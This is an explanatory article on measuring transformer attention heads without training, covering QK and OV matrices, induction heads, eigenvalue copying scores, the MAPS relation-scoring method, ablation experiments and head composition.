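# Measuring attention heads without training, and what the measurements show about learned mechanisms

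## What can be measured on an attention head without training anything?

An attention head is a component of a transformer, the neural network design behind nearly all current language models. A transformer processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and its attention heads move information from one token's position to another's. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to reverse-engineer trained networks, and they want to know what each head computes. Some of their methods involve training a second, smaller model on the first one's internal activity. The measurements covered here require no further training. A researcher either does arithmetic on a head's weights, the numbers set during training, or runs the trained model on chosen text and records what the head does.

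Both approaches work on any checkpoint, a copy of a model's weights saved at one point in training. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, saved 200 checkpoints of each of their small models, one every 50 training steps, which let them follow individual heads from random weights to a fully formed mechanism.

### From tokens to logits

A transformer first looks up each token in the embedding, a matrix $W_E$ that holds one vector per vocabulary entry. This vector starts a running sum at the token's position, which *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the residual stream. Every layer reads from the sum and adds its own output to it. After the last layer, another matrix, the unembedding $W_U$, converts the vector at a position into one score, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary.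 A softmax turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing each result by the total. Since the stream is a sum and the unembedding is linear, each head adds its own share to the logits, as *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) shows by expanding the formula.

Most models contain MLP layers between the attention layers. These apply a nonlinear function to each position separately, so a researcher can't multiply weight matrices through them as through attention. Most models also apply layer normalisation (LayerNorm) before a layer reads from the stream. LayerNorm subtracts the vector's mean, divides by its standard deviation, multiplies by learned weights and adds a learned bias. Every step except the division is fixed and can be folded into the next weight matrix. The division depends on the input,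 so weights alone give a head's effect only up to a scale that varies from position to position.

Models also differ in what they learn to predict. An autoregressive model learns to predict each token from the tokens before it, and can't attend to later positions. A masked model, such as BERT, learns to fill in tokens hidden during training, and can attend to positions on both sides. Elhage and colleagues worked out their algebra for autoregressive models, but the formulas for a single head also hold for masked models if the set of positions it can attend to is changed.

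### Where a head attends and what it writes

Write $x_i$ for the residual stream at position $i$. A head multiplies it by three learned matrices to get a query $q_i = W_Q x_i$, a key $k_i = W_K x_i$ and a value $v_i = W_V x_i$. These are short vectors, typically of 64 entries where the stream has 768. The score between a position $i$ and a position $j$ is the dot product of the query at $i$ and the key at $j$, scaled by the square root of the head's size:

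$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_{head}}}$$

A softmax over all permitted $j$ turns the scores into attention weights $A_{ij}$, which are positive and sum to one. The head then averages the values with these weights and maps the result back to the size of the stream with a fourth matrix, $W_O$. Substituting the definitions of query, key and value gives

$$s_{ij} = \frac{x_i^\top (W_Q^\top W_K)\, x_j}{\sqrt{d_{head}}}, \qquad h_i = \sum_j A_{ij}\,(W_O W_V)\, x_j .$$

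The four matrices appear only in two products. The QK matrix, $W_{QK} = W_Q^\top W_K$, fixes the scores, and the OV matrix, $W_{OV} = W_O W_V$, fixes what the head adds to the stream for each position it attends to. The products are also the right objects to study because the factors are partly arbitrary: anyone could double $W_Q$ and halve $W_K$ without changing the model's output at all. (Ferrando and colleagues write vectors as rows, so their products run in the opposite order. Models with rotary position encoding put a rotation between query and key, and for them the effective QK matrix depends on the distance between the two tokens.)

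Suppose a head processes the text "Anna met Ben and Anna", with each word as one token. At the last position, its QK matrix gives a score of 3 for "met" and 0 for each of the other four words. Since $e^3$ is about 20.1, the softmax gives "met" a weight of 20.1/24.1, or 0.83, and each other word 0.04. Suppose the OV matrix is a copying matrix that would raise the attended word's logit by 4 at full attention. The head then raises the logit of "met" by about 3.3, making "met" more likely to come next.

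Replacing the OV matrix with one that maps a past-tense verb to its present tense leaves the attention weights unchanged, but the head now raises the logit of "meets" instead of "met". If we restore the copying matrix and change the QK matrix so that the word just before the current one gets the high attention score, the head still copies, but it copies "and".

Elhage and colleagues use a thought experiment to justify analyzing the QK and OV matrices separately, even though both act in every run. They imagine running a model without MLP layers once to record all its attention weights, then running it again with those weights frozen. In the second run, the logits are a linear function of the tokens, and the OV matrices alone determine that function. The separation also explains a kind of error in their one-layer models. Some heads attend from "in" or "at" back to "keep" and raise the logits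 of "mind" and "bay", as in "keep in mind" and "keep at bay". Because the OV matrix receives no information about which word is attending, the same head must also make "keep in bay" and "keep at mind" more likely.

Elhage and colleagues express a head's weights in terms of tokens by multiplying in the embedding and unembedding matrices. Each entry of $W_E^\top W_{QK} W_E$ gives the attention score between two tokens, and each entry of $W_U W_{OV} W_E$ gives the effect of attending to one token on the logit of another. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, each matrix has 2.5 billion entries, so researchers rely on summary statistics. The matrices are complete only for heads in the first layer, because later heads also read what earlier heads and MLP layers have added to the residual stream.

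### Induction heads

Elhage and colleagues call the copying head in the example an induction head. After a sequence [A][B] … [A], it raises the probability of [B]. They found such heads in two-layer attention-only models but not in one-layer models. This difference follows from the formulas. To attend from the second "Anna" to "met", the head needs a key at "met" that carries information about the preceding word. In the first layer, the stream at "met" contains only "met" itself and perhaps its position. By the second layer, an earlier head that always attends one token back has added information about "Anna" to the stream at "met". The induction head's key includes this information, and its query at the second "Anna" matches it.

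Olsson and colleagues later defined induction heads by their behaviour, because weights are much harder to analyse in large models with MLP layers. On a repeated sequence of random tokens, an induction head must attend to the token that followed the previous occurrence of the current one (prefix matching), and its output must raise the logit of the token it attends to (copying). Because the tokens are random, statistics learned from ordinary text don't help to predict them.

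Some papers drop the copying condition. *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (2024) labels induction heads by prefix matching alone, on the grounds that many less relevant heads also copy strongly, and *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning* (2025) does the same. This is a reasonable way to find candidates, but it only tests where a head attends, not what it writes.

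### Turning the label into predictions

A mechanistic hypothesis about a head specifies what information determines where the head attends, what it writes when it attends there, and which part of the model's output depends on the result. For example, calling a head an induction head implies at least four things that could turn out false. Saying that a head "has to do with grammar" is too vague to qualify, because it is consistent with any matrix and any attention pattern.

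A researcher can check two properties of an induction head from the model's weights alone, without running the model. Let $W_{OV}^{prev}$ be the OV matrix of the earlier head that attends one token back. The matrix $W_E^\top W_{QK} W_{OV}^{prev} W_E$ gives the part of the induction head's attention score that depends on the token before the attended position, and it should give high scores when that token matches the current one. The matrix $W_U W_{OV} W_E$ should raise each token's own logit. The usual summary of each matrix is an eigenvalue score, which is high when the matrix tends to map tokens onto themselves.

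Elhage and colleagues checked both signatures in a two-layer model, and all its induction heads stood out on both. They noted that the test might be circular, since they had first noticed these heads by their strong connection to an earlier head and were now examining that same connection. They answered that a strong connection could have had either sign, and its strength did not require it to match like with like. This seems right, and the same reasoning applies to other heads. A successful prediction is stronger evidence when the head could still have failed it after being selected.

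The third prediction is about the head's behaviour when the input is 50 random tokens followed by the same 50. At position 60, the head should attend to position 11, because positions 10 and 60 hold the same token. The prefix-matching score is the average of this attention over positions. This is a forward-pass measurement, which runs the model without changing it.

The fourth prediction is that the model copies less well without the head. Researchers can test this with an ablation, replacing the head's output with zeros or an average and comparing the model's predictions before and after. In patching, they instead replace the output with the one the same head produced on a different prompt. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (Rai, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of inserting an activation from a run on "The capital city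 of Italy is" into a run on "The capital city of France is". If the model becomes less likely to answer "Paris", the component was necessary for that answer. In the reverse experiment, researchers insert an activation from the France run into the Italy run. If this recovers "Paris", the component is sufficient to restore the answer to some degree. Neither procedure requires training, but both change the model's computation, so they provide a different kind of evidence from a score calculated without intervening.

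Replacing a head's output with zeros may give later layers an input they never received in training, in which case the damage reflects the unfamiliar input as much as the loss of the head. Replacing the output with its average can also fail. Rai and colleagues mention activations that lie on a circle, whose average is the centre, a point that no real input produces. Ablation also measures only what the model loses when the rest of the model stays in place. Olsson and colleagues note that if two heads do similar work, removing one may have little effect.

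A head can meet some of the four predictions and fail others. In GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, Olsson and colleagues saw evidence of another mechanism for the same behaviour. An earlier head finds the previous copy of the current token and passes on its position, and the induction head shifts that position forward by one. Such a head would pass the test on repeated tokens but fail the first weight test. It would be reasonable to conclude that it behaves as an induction head but doesn't use the proposed mechanism.

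### Why do without a trained probe?

A fourth kind of evidence comes from a probe, a small classifier that a researcher trains on a model's activations. A probe can recover a word's part of speech from the activations even if the model doesn't represent parts of speech, because the probe can learn them during its own training. It could memorise that "walk" is a verb, to use the example in *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025), and would then need the activations only to identify the word.

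In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) tested how well probes can learn meaningless labels. They randomly assigned each word in the vocabulary one of 45 tags and trained probes to predict the tags from the activations of ELMo, a language model that predates BERT. A probe with one hidden layer reached 97.3% accuracy on real parts of speech and 92.8% on the random tags. A linear probe reached 97.2% on the real task but only 71.2% on the random one. The difference between the two accuracies, which Hewitt and Liang call selectivity, is 4.5 points for the probe with a hidden layer and 26.0 for the linear probe.

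The choice of metric can reverse a comparison. With linear probes, ELMo's first layer had higher accuracy than its second (97.2% vs. 96.6%), but the second had higher selectivity (31.4 vs. 26.0). Comparing two models with probes involves the same ambiguity.

Subtracting a probe's accuracy on random tags is also a disputed remedy. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that giving each word a fixed random tag removes the ambiguity of real language, where "love" can be a noun or a verb, and so makes pure memorisation the best strategy. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that accuracy on the random tags dropped substantially when the probed model had random weights. That accuracy therefore reflects the representation as well as the probe, so subtracting it does not cleanly isolate what the probe learned by itself.

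A measurement that uses no fitted classifier avoids the risk of the classifier learning the task itself, but it can still be wrong in other ways. Researchers still choose the formula, the prompts and the threshold, and if they adjust these until the expected heads stand out, they have done some fitting by hand. The score may also measure something close to the hypothesized property rather than the property itself. For example, Elhage and colleagues point out that a matrix can have only positive eigenvalues and still lower the logits of some of the tokens it should copy. A high score is also hard to interpret without knowing what random weights would have scored.

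### Three strengths of claim

The predictions about induction heads support claims of different strength. The weakest claim is that the head has a certain structure, such as an OV matrix that maps tokens to themselves. This can be true even if the head never attends to anything worth copying. A stronger claim is that the head behaves in a certain way on the tested inputs, for instance that it attends to the right token in repeated random sequences. The strongest is that the model relies on the head for the behaviour, so that it copies less well without the head. Weight-only measurements test structure directly and forward-pass measurements test behaviour directly, but testing reliance requires an intervention.

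In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) make similar distinctions using Judea Pearl's causal ladder, whose levels are association, intervention and counterfactuals, in that order. Evidence at one level is not enough to support a claim at the next. On their account, an ablation shows that removing a component changes the output on average over the prompts tested. It does not show that the behaviour arises only in that component, or what would have happened on one particular prompt under a different intervention.

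Removing a head can damage copying because the model relies on that head for fluent text in general, so the damage alone doesn't show that the model relies on it for copying in particular. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) proposes an evidence standard for claims about how models explain themselves, which addresses this problem by requiring a comparison with components of the same layer, kind and general importance. For an induction head, this would mean removing other heads whose loss hurts ordinary prediction about as much, and checking that copying suffers less.

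Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, audited ten hand-picked interpretability papers that use causal vocabulary. None had a section on the assumptions its causal claims need, and the papers repeatedly cited measures such as ablation effects as causal support without stating those assumptions. A second audit of 30 papers with two coders found a similar pattern, though its exact counts depended on the coding rules.

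Olsson and colleagues grade their evidence that induction heads produce most of the improvement in prediction over a long context. They call it "strong" and "causal" for small attention-only models, but "medium" and "correlational" for their large models, where they had no ablations.

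## What do one head's weights show?

A head's OV matrix shows how much each logit rises or falls when the head attends to a given token. This description consists of billions of numbers and is exact only for heads in the first layer. Researchers have therefore had to find ways to summarise the numbers and to check how well they describe heads in later layers.

### The token-to-token matrix

To express a head's output in terms of tokens, a researcher multiplies the embedding, the OV matrix and the unembedding:

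$$M = W_E^\top\, W_{OV}^\top\, W_U^\top .$$

This is the transpose of the matrix $W_U W_{OV} W_E$ introduced earlier. It has a row for each attended token and a column for each token whose logit the head might change. Large positive numbers along the diagonal mean tokens raise their own logits when the head attends to them. A large positive number in the row for "France" and the column for "Paris" means the head makes "Paris" more likely when it attends to "France".

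### A copying score from eigenvalues

Elhage and colleagues wanted a single number that would show whether a head copies. They used eigenvectors, the vectors that a matrix rescales without changing their direction, except perhaps to reverse it. The scaling factor is the eigenvalue. An eigenvector of the token-to-token matrix is a weighted group of tokens, and a positive eigenvalue means that attending to the group raises the logits of that same group. The group might be as narrow as the different capitalisations of one word or as broad as all plural words. The eigenvalue copying score is

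$$\text{score} = \frac{\sum_i \lambda_i}{\sum_i |\lambda_i|},$$

which runs from −1 to 1. Some eigenvalues are complex numbers, which means that the matrix rotates vectors as well as stretching them. These come in pairs whose imaginary parts cancel in the numerator but still count in the denominator. The pair $3+4i$ and $3-4i$, for instance, adds 6 to the numerator and 10 to the denominator, so rotation pulls the score towards zero.

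A random matrix has about as many positive eigenvalues as negative ones and scores near 0. Elhage and colleagues saw this pattern in OV matrices with random initial weights. In a trained one-layer model, they used this measure to judge that 10 of the 12 heads were copying, and the result agreed with their reading of the expanded matrices.

Computing the eigenvalues of a matrix with 50,000 rows and columns would be very slow, but nearly all of them are zero. Everything the head moves passes through a value vector of perhaps 64 entries, so $M$ is the product of a tall matrix $A = W_E^\top W_V^\top$, with 64 columns, and a wide matrix $B = W_O^\top W_U^\top$, with 64 rows. Multiplying them in the opposite order gives $BA$, which is only 64 by 64 and has the same nonzero eigenvalues. To see why, suppose $ABv = \lambda v$ and $\lambda$ isn't zero. Then $Bv$ isn't zero either, and $BA(Bv) = B(ABv)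 = \lambda Bv$, so $\lambda$ is also an eigenvalue of $BA$. The same argument works in the other direction. The other 49,936 eigenvalues of $M$ are zero and add nothing to the score.

### Why a perfect score doesn't guarantee copying

Compare two heads in a model with a vocabulary of three tokens:

$$M_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 & 0\\ 0 & 2 & 0\\ 0 & 0 & 2\end{pmatrix}, \qquad M_2 = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 3 & 3\\ 0 & 1 & 3\\ 0 & 0 & 1\end{pmatrix}.$$

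The first head copies every token. Its eigenvalues are 2, 2 and 2, so it scores 6/6 = 1. The second head's matrix has only zeros below its diagonal, so its eigenvalues are the diagonal entries 1, 1 and 1, and it also scores 1. But when this head attends to the first token, it raises that token's logit by 1 and the other two logits by 3. When it attends to the second token, it raises the third token's logit most. It raises the attended token's logit most only when that token is the third.

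A head can get a perfect score even if attending to a token lowers that token's own logit. For example, a head whose matrix has rows (4, −3) and (2, −1) has eigenvalues 2 and 1. Whichever of the two tokens it attends to, it raises the first token's logit and lowers the second's.

These failures are possible because the sum of a matrix's eigenvalues equals the sum of its diagonal. The score's numerator is therefore the total amount by which tokens raise their own logits, and it doesn't measure whether they raise other logits more. Elhage and colleagues describe a matrix with only positive eigenvalues as "copying on average". Because positive eigenvalues seem unlikely by default, the researchers consider them strong evidence of copying, but not proof.

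They also discuss counting how many tokens raise their own logit more than any other, or at least have it among the few logits they raise most. By the stricter count, the second matrix above copies one token in three. They weren't sure that any of these definitions fully captures copying, partly because heads also copy in looser senses. In slightly larger models, they often saw heads that copy a mixture of gender, number and tense from nearby words, which helps the model choose pronouns and conjugate verbs.

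The score can also change when the model's predictions don't. Subtracting 2 from every entry of $M_1$ leaves the probabilities the same, because a softmax is unaffected by a shift applied equally to all the logits. But the eigenvalues become 2, 2 and −4, and the score falls from 1 to 0. Subtracting each row's average from that row before computing the eigenvalues removes the problem. This correction matters most when comparing models, whose unembeddings may contain different amounts of this shift.

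### Heads in later layers

Both the matrix and the copying score are computed as if the head read token embeddings and the unembedding read the head's output directly. In later layers the residual stream also holds what earlier layers have added, so the head's real input may differ considerably from the vector that $M$ uses. The head's output may also serve later layers instead of the unembedding. For example, an earlier head that attends one token back can supply an induction head with the information it needs without making any sensible change to the logits. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), a survey of interpretability methods, gives this as the main limitation of reading internal vectors through the unembedding, because the method relies on those vectors sharing a space with the output vocabulary.

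A partial remedy is to pass each embedding through the model's first MLP layer before multiplying it by the OV matrix. Following earlier work, *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters* (Elhelo and Geva, 2024) does this for five of the six models it studies. The first MLP adds to a token's vector before any head from the second layer onwards receives it, so the MLP's output can be closer to those heads' actual input. Because the MLP processes each position separately, its output for a single embedding depends on only one token, and the matrix still has one row per token.

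This step doesn't account for what the first attention layer or later layers add, or for anything the model has worked out from context. It also doesn't always improve the results. For Llama-3.1 70B, a large model from Meta, Elhelo and Geva got better results from the plain embeddings and used those instead. That is reasonable, but it means they chose one step of the method based on its results. A strict definition of reading weights would also exclude the step. For example, *Same Fix, Different Weights* (2026), in which the language model Claude had to infer heads' roles from weights, allowed any analysis of the weights but prohibited running any component on inputs.

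### Looking for relations other than copying

Copying is only one possible relation between the token a head attends to and the token it promotes. Elhelo and Geva's method, MAPS (Mapping Attention head ParameterS), tests for any relation that a researcher can write as pairs of single tokens, such as (Bulgaria, Sofia) and (Chile, Santiago) for "country to capital".

For each pair, the researcher finds the first token's row in $M$, ranks the whole vocabulary by the numbers in that row, and checks whether the second token is among the top $k$. The relation score is the fraction of pairs that pass:

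$$\phi_R(M) = \frac{\text{number of pairs } (s,t) \text{ with } t \text{ in the top } k \text{ of row } s}{\text{number of pairs}} .$$

Elhelo and Geva usually set $k$ to 10, but they use 1 as a stricter test for copying words or names. They raise these values to 25 and 3 for the Llama models because Llama's vocabulary of about 130,000 tokens contains more variants of each word. For example, it has over a dozen tokens for "water", including foreign words, and several of these could rank above the intended answer. To look for heads that suppress a relation, they apply the same test to the row with its signs reversed.

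They say that a head implements a relation if its score reaches 15%. GPT-2's vocabulary yields 43 country–capital pairs, so a head needs to succeed on only 7 of them, and one that qualifies may be far from reliable at matching countries to capitals. But it is very unlikely to have qualified through random ordering alone, because a token has only about a 1 in 5,000 chance of landing in the top 10 of a randomly ordered vocabulary of 50,000.

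Elhelo and Geva tested 20 relations in six models: two Llama-3.1 models, two Pythia models, Phi-2 and GPT-2 xl. The relations covered grammar ("big" to "bigger"), spelling (a word to its first letter), facts and translation. They couldn't test every relation in every model because some vocabularies had too few single-token pairs.

MAPS also found the heads in GPT-2 small that earlier researchers had identified as copying or suppressing names in one task. It found 21 more name-copying heads, including six that the earlier work had labelled as backups, which take over when researchers remove the main ones. It missed two other backups. Because MAPS scores every head, it can find heads that played no part in the task the earlier researchers studied.

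### Starting from the head instead of the relation

Testing a head against a predefined list of relations can only find relations on that list, so Elhelo and Geva also use a second procedure that starts with the tokens the head affects most. For each token, they multiply the embedding by the OV matrix and divide the length of the result by the embedding's original length. They call the tokens with the highest ratios salient. Using a ratio keeps tokens with long embeddings from dominating the ranking.

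GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, was asked to describe any pattern in the 30 most salient tokens for each head in GPT-2 xl and Pythia 6.9B and the five tokens that each one promotes most. One Pythia head, for example, maps "week" to "month", "month" to "year" and "years" to "decade". GPT-4o described a pattern for 62% of the 2,224 heads. The rate was 60–96% in the middle and upper layers but 20–60% in the early and last ones. The low rate in early layers fits the difficulty of interpreting heads whose outputs serve later layers.

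Five graduate students then checked a random sample of 272 heads. In 80% of cases, they agreed with GPT-4o about whether a pattern was present. In 87% of the disagreements, or about one head in six overall, GPT-4o had described a pattern that the students couldn't see, so 62% is probably too high.

Simpler methods can also produce a list of tokens from a head. *Tracing Facts or just Copies?* (2025) splits the OV matrix into its singular vectors, the directions along which it acts most strongly, and converts these to tokens. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (2026) lists the tokens whose unembedding vectors lie most nearly within the directions a head uses. Such lists can suggest a topic, but Elhelo and Geva object that an earlier method based on singular vectors doesn't show which input leads to which output. A head associated with "France"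 and "Paris" could map the country to the capital, the capital to the country, or each word to itself.

### Do the scores match what heads do?

Elhelo and Geva compared the relation scores with what heads output when the model runs. They put each word in four prompts, such as "This is a document about England", and recorded every head's output at the position of the word. They multiplied this output by the unembedding and applied the same top-$k$ rule to get a second relation score for each head. They then measured the correlation between the two scores across all the heads in a model.

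They ran the test in two ways, first forcing each head to attend only to the word itself, then letting it attend wherever it normally would. With forced attention, 16 of the 19 relations they tested in Llama-3.1 8B had correlations between 0.71 and 0.95. Forcing attention removes the effect of where the head attends, so this result mainly shows that the vectors behind $M$ are a good substitute for the vectors that heads actually take as input, which was far from certain for heads deep in a model.

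Letting heads attend freely made little difference to the correlation for some relations. It stayed at 0.95 for copying names and 0.85 for country to capital. But it fell from 0.78 to 0.62 for "word to compound" ("hot" to "hotdog"), and from 0.67 to 0.36 for "word to last letter". Some drops were larger in other models. In Pythia 6.9B, the correlation for copying fell from 0.88 to 0.45.

Elhelo and Geva suggest that some heads switch operations depending on context. A simpler explanation for many cases is that the head doesn't attend to the word. One head in GPT-2 small has a name-copying score of 0.88 when computed from its weights. When the model was run, the same head with the same OV matrix scored 0.23 on the prompt "This is a document about" and 0.92 on a prompt that gave examples of repeated names.

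The correlations also need care because a handful of heads can determine them when nearly all the others score close to zero. In Llama-3.1 8B, only two heads reach the 15% threshold for "word to last letter", and none do for "work to location" ("chef" to "kitchen"), whose correlation is just 0.44 with forced attention.

The relation scores also generalized to words that the tokenizer splits into several tokens, even though $M$ has no row for such words. Elhelo and Geva made 64 comparisons across GPT-2 xl and the two Pythia models. In 53 of them, the correlation for multi-token words was higher than for single-token words or at most 0.05 lower.

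### Removing the heads that MAPS finds

For each relation, Elhelo and Geva also ranked the heads by relation score, set the outputs of the top heads to zero, and tested the model on prompts that depend on the relation, such as "The capital of France is". For comparison, they instead removed the same number of random heads from the rest of the model. As a control, they also tested the model without the relation heads on other relations. The table gives accuracies for Pythia 12B on seven of the ten relations they report for it.

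| Relation | Heads that reach 15% | Heads removed | Accuracy before | Relation heads removed | Random heads removed | Control tasks, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country to capital | 31 | 75 | 0.97 | 0.00 | 0.95 | 0.89, 0.90 |
| Year to following year | 22 | 56 | 0.92 | 0.00 | 0.87 | 0.83, 0.79 |
| Country to language | 30 | 94 | 1.00 | 0.08 | 0.96 | 0.89, 0.89 |
| Name copying | 23 | 150 | 1.00 | 0.24 | 1.00 | 0.90, 0.92 |
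| Adjective to comparative | 28 | 150 | 0.91 | 0.20 | 0.82 | 0.92, 0.63 |
| Word to first letter | 13 | 150 | 0.91 | 0.34 | 0.87 | 0.91, 0.74 |
| Copying | 9 | 150 | 1.00 | 0.68 | 1.00 | 0.95, 0.88 |

Removing the heads that the ranking picks out for capitals leaves the model completely unable to name capitals but doesn't hurt its performance on the control tasks. This is good evidence that the ranking finds heads the model needs for this relation in particular. The evidence is weaker for comparatives, because removing the heads picked out for them also substantially hurts performance on the control tasks.

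However, the experiment doesn't validate the 15% threshold, because Elhelo and Geva removed heads with any score above zero, up to a limit of 150 for this model. Most of the heads they removed had therefore not qualified as relation heads. For copying, they removed 150 heads although only 9 reached the threshold, and the model still got 68% of the answers right.

The random heads are also a weak baseline, because they can come from any layer, while the heads that reach the threshold lie mostly in the middle and upper layers. A stricter test would draw the random heads from those same layers. The control tasks partly make up for this, because removing heads with a large general effect should also hurt performance on those tasks.

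Results in the Llama models were more mixed. Removing 150 heads from Llama-3.1 8B reduced its copying accuracy from 1.00 to 0.06. But removing 154 heads from Llama-3.1 70B had no effect on its ability to match nouns with pronouns, and removing 54 heads from the 8B model slightly improved its translation into Spanish. Other heads or the MLP layers may be able to do what the removed heads did. Elhelo and Geva removed the relation heads' outputs only at the last position of the prompt, so these heads may also matter at earlier positions.

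### How many random matrices would pass?

Elhelo and Geva worried that their low threshold might pick up similarities between token embeddings instead of information in the heads' weights. To check this, they replaced the heads in each layer with random matrices and counted how many reached 15% on some relation. In GPT-2 xl, 5 of 1,200 random matrices did, compared with 250 of the trained heads. No random matrices did in the other five models.

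The random matrices differ from real heads in an important property, their rank. Elhelo and Geva drew them at the full size of the OV matrix, from a normal distribution with the layer's average and standard deviation. In GPT-2 xl, such a matrix has 1,600 rows and columns and almost certainly has full rank, so its outputs can point in any of 1,600 independent directions. A real OV matrix is the same size, but *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) notes that its rank is only the size of the head, which is 64 in this model.

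Using random matrices of the right rank wouldn't change the average relation score much. If the entries average zero, a random matrix sends any single word's vector in a random direction whether its rank is 64 or full, so the intended answer has the same chance of reaching the top 10. But a rank-64 matrix puts the outputs for all words in the same 64 dimensions, so outputs for unrelated words resemble each other more by chance. Their cosine similarity (0 for perpendicular vectors, 1 for parallel ones) would typically be about 0.125 away from zero, compared with 0.025 for a full-rank matrix.

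If a rank-64 matrix happens to promote "they" when it attends to "viewers", it is more likely to promote "they" for other nouns too. It could then pass on many noun–pronoun pairs at once, while other matrices would pass on none. The scores would vary more around the same average, and more of them could exceed 15%, so the published counts may understate how often an untrained head would qualify. The gap between 5 and 250 is large enough that this probably wouldn't overturn the result, but the zeros for the other models are less informative than they look. Drawing the value and output matrices separately and multiplying them would fix the problem.

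Even with that fix, comparing heads with random matrices would not fully resolve the original worry. "France" and "Paris" may have similar vectors, and a random matrix destroys that similarity. A head that passed vectors through almost unchanged would preserve it, and could promote "Paris" simply because its vector is close to that of "France". The natural control is the identity matrix, which leaves vectors unchanged. Elhelo and Geva report that many name-copying heads in GPT-2 medium also qualify for country to capital, country to language and year to following year. Those heads may perform several distinct operations, or they may only copy their input approximately and so promote tokens with similar vectors.

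### Where a head attends

The matrix $M$ contains no information about where a head attends, which depends on the QK matrix. Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models*, worked this out for the first layer of GPT-2 small. In that layer, the residual stream at position $i$ holds only the token's embedding $e_i$ and a learned vector $p_i$ for the position. Even LayerNorm's division by the standard deviation $\sigma_i$ depends on nothing else. If the fixed parts of LayerNorm are folded into the weights, the attention score splits into six terms:

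$$\sqrt{d_{head}}\; s_{ij} = \frac{e_i^\top W_{QK}\, e_j + p_i^\top W_{QK}\, p_j + e_i^\top W_{QK}\, p_j + p_i^\top W_{QK}\, e_j}{\sigma_i \sigma_j} + \frac{b^\top e_j + b^\top p_j}{\sigma_j} .$$

The first term compares the two tokens, the second compares their positions, and the next two mix tokens with positions. The vector $b$ comes from the constant that GPT-2 adds to every query, and it makes some tokens and positions attract attention whatever the current token is. The formula omits anything that depends only on $i$, since that shifts all the scores at a position equally and doesn't change the softmax's output.

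Kamoda and colleagues wanted to explain how GPT-2 reassembles words that its tokenizer has split, a process they call detokenization. "Sapiens", for example, becomes "sap" and "iens". They fixed "iens" as the current token and ranked all 50,257 tokens by the first term. For head 7, the top two were "sap" and "Al", as in "Aliens". They then scored how well each head ranks tokens that often precede the current one in real text above the others, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Head 7 averaged 0.88. Head 1 averaged 0.40 because it gives the highest scores to tokens identical to the current one.

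The position terms favour nearby tokens. One rises steadily with the position of the attended token, and the other goes up and down in waves. Kamoda and colleagues used these two terms alone to predict each head's attention to each earlier position, then measured the average attention from position 500 on real text. The prediction was close for head 7 but wrong for head 1. They attribute the error to the token comparison, which ranges from about −50 to 100 in head 1, while the position comparison ranges only from about −40 to 0.

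The decomposition is exact when it includes all six terms, so this failure doesn't count against it. The failure shows what can go wrong when someone keeps only the terms that seem relevant. In this case, the size of the omitted term was visible in the weights and could have served as a warning.

The approach doesn't transfer easily to newer models. Many use rotary position encoding instead of learned position vectors, and models such as Llama 3 have no constants in their queries, so the last two terms vanish. Later layers are a bigger obstacle. In an attention-only model with 12 heads per layer, second-layer queries and keys can each carry information from the token itself or from any of the 12 earlier heads. The score then splits into 13 × 13 = 169 terms, most of which depend on where the earlier heads attended. Scores computed from two heads' weights can suggest which of these terms matter,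 but a model with MLP layers can't be fully expanded this way.

### Sorting heads by their QK matrices

Researchers can also summarise a QK matrix without working out what each term means. *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers* (2025) applies the eigenvalue ratio to the QK matrices of a one-layer model with two heads, and gets −0.06 and −0.65. It describes the second head's attention as inhibitory overall. That description can mislead, because attention weights always sum to one, so a head with negative scores doesn't attend less than other heads. At most, it tends to attend to things that don't match the current position.

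Heads can also be grouped by the distribution of their QK matrices' singular values, which measure how strongly a matrix acts along each of its main directions. A few large values mean that the head's attention depends on a few features of the stream, while a flatter distribution means that it depends on many. As with eigenvalues, the calculation needs only a matrix the size of the head. Other comparisons use how symmetric the QK matrix is.

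It is less clear what heads in the same group have in common functionally. Singular values don't depend on directions, so rotating all the queries changes which tokens the head attends to but leaves the singular values unchanged. Two heads could have identical singular values even if one attends to the previous verb and the other to an opening bracket.

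## Do weights show which heads feed which?

Whether one head can use another's output depends on which directions of the residual stream each head reads from and writes to. A head's singular values don't specify these directions. If an earlier head writes to directions that a later head's query, key or value matrix reads from, information can pass between them, even across several layers. A researcher can measure this overlap without running the model.

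### Query, key and value composition

Elhage and colleagues call this kind of connection composition and distinguish three types by where the earlier head's output enters the later head. An induction head relies on key composition, because an earlier head supplies its keys with information about the preceding token.

*Talking Heads* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2024) studies the other two types of composition in GPT-2 small, using prompts such as "Then, John and Mary went to the store. John gave a drink to", which should end with "Mary". A mover head copies a name from earlier in the prompt. Inhibition heads write information that enters the mover head's query and makes it attend less to "John", which is query composition. The inhibition heads receive a signal through their values from a duplicate-token head, which attends from a repeated token back to its earlier occurrence. This is value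 composition.

Each type corresponds to a product of two matrices. Writing $W$ for the earlier head's matrices and $W'$ for the later head's, the products are

$$\text{query: } W_{QK}'^{\top} W_{OV}, \qquad \text{key: } W'_{QK} W_{OV}, \qquad \text{value: } W'_{OV} W_{OV}.$$

In each case, the earlier head's OV matrix acts first, and the later head's matrix acts on the result. The composition score is the norm of the product divided by the product of the norms:

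$$CS(A, B) = \frac{\lVert AB \rVert_F}{\lVert A \rVert_F\, \lVert B \rVert_F}.$$

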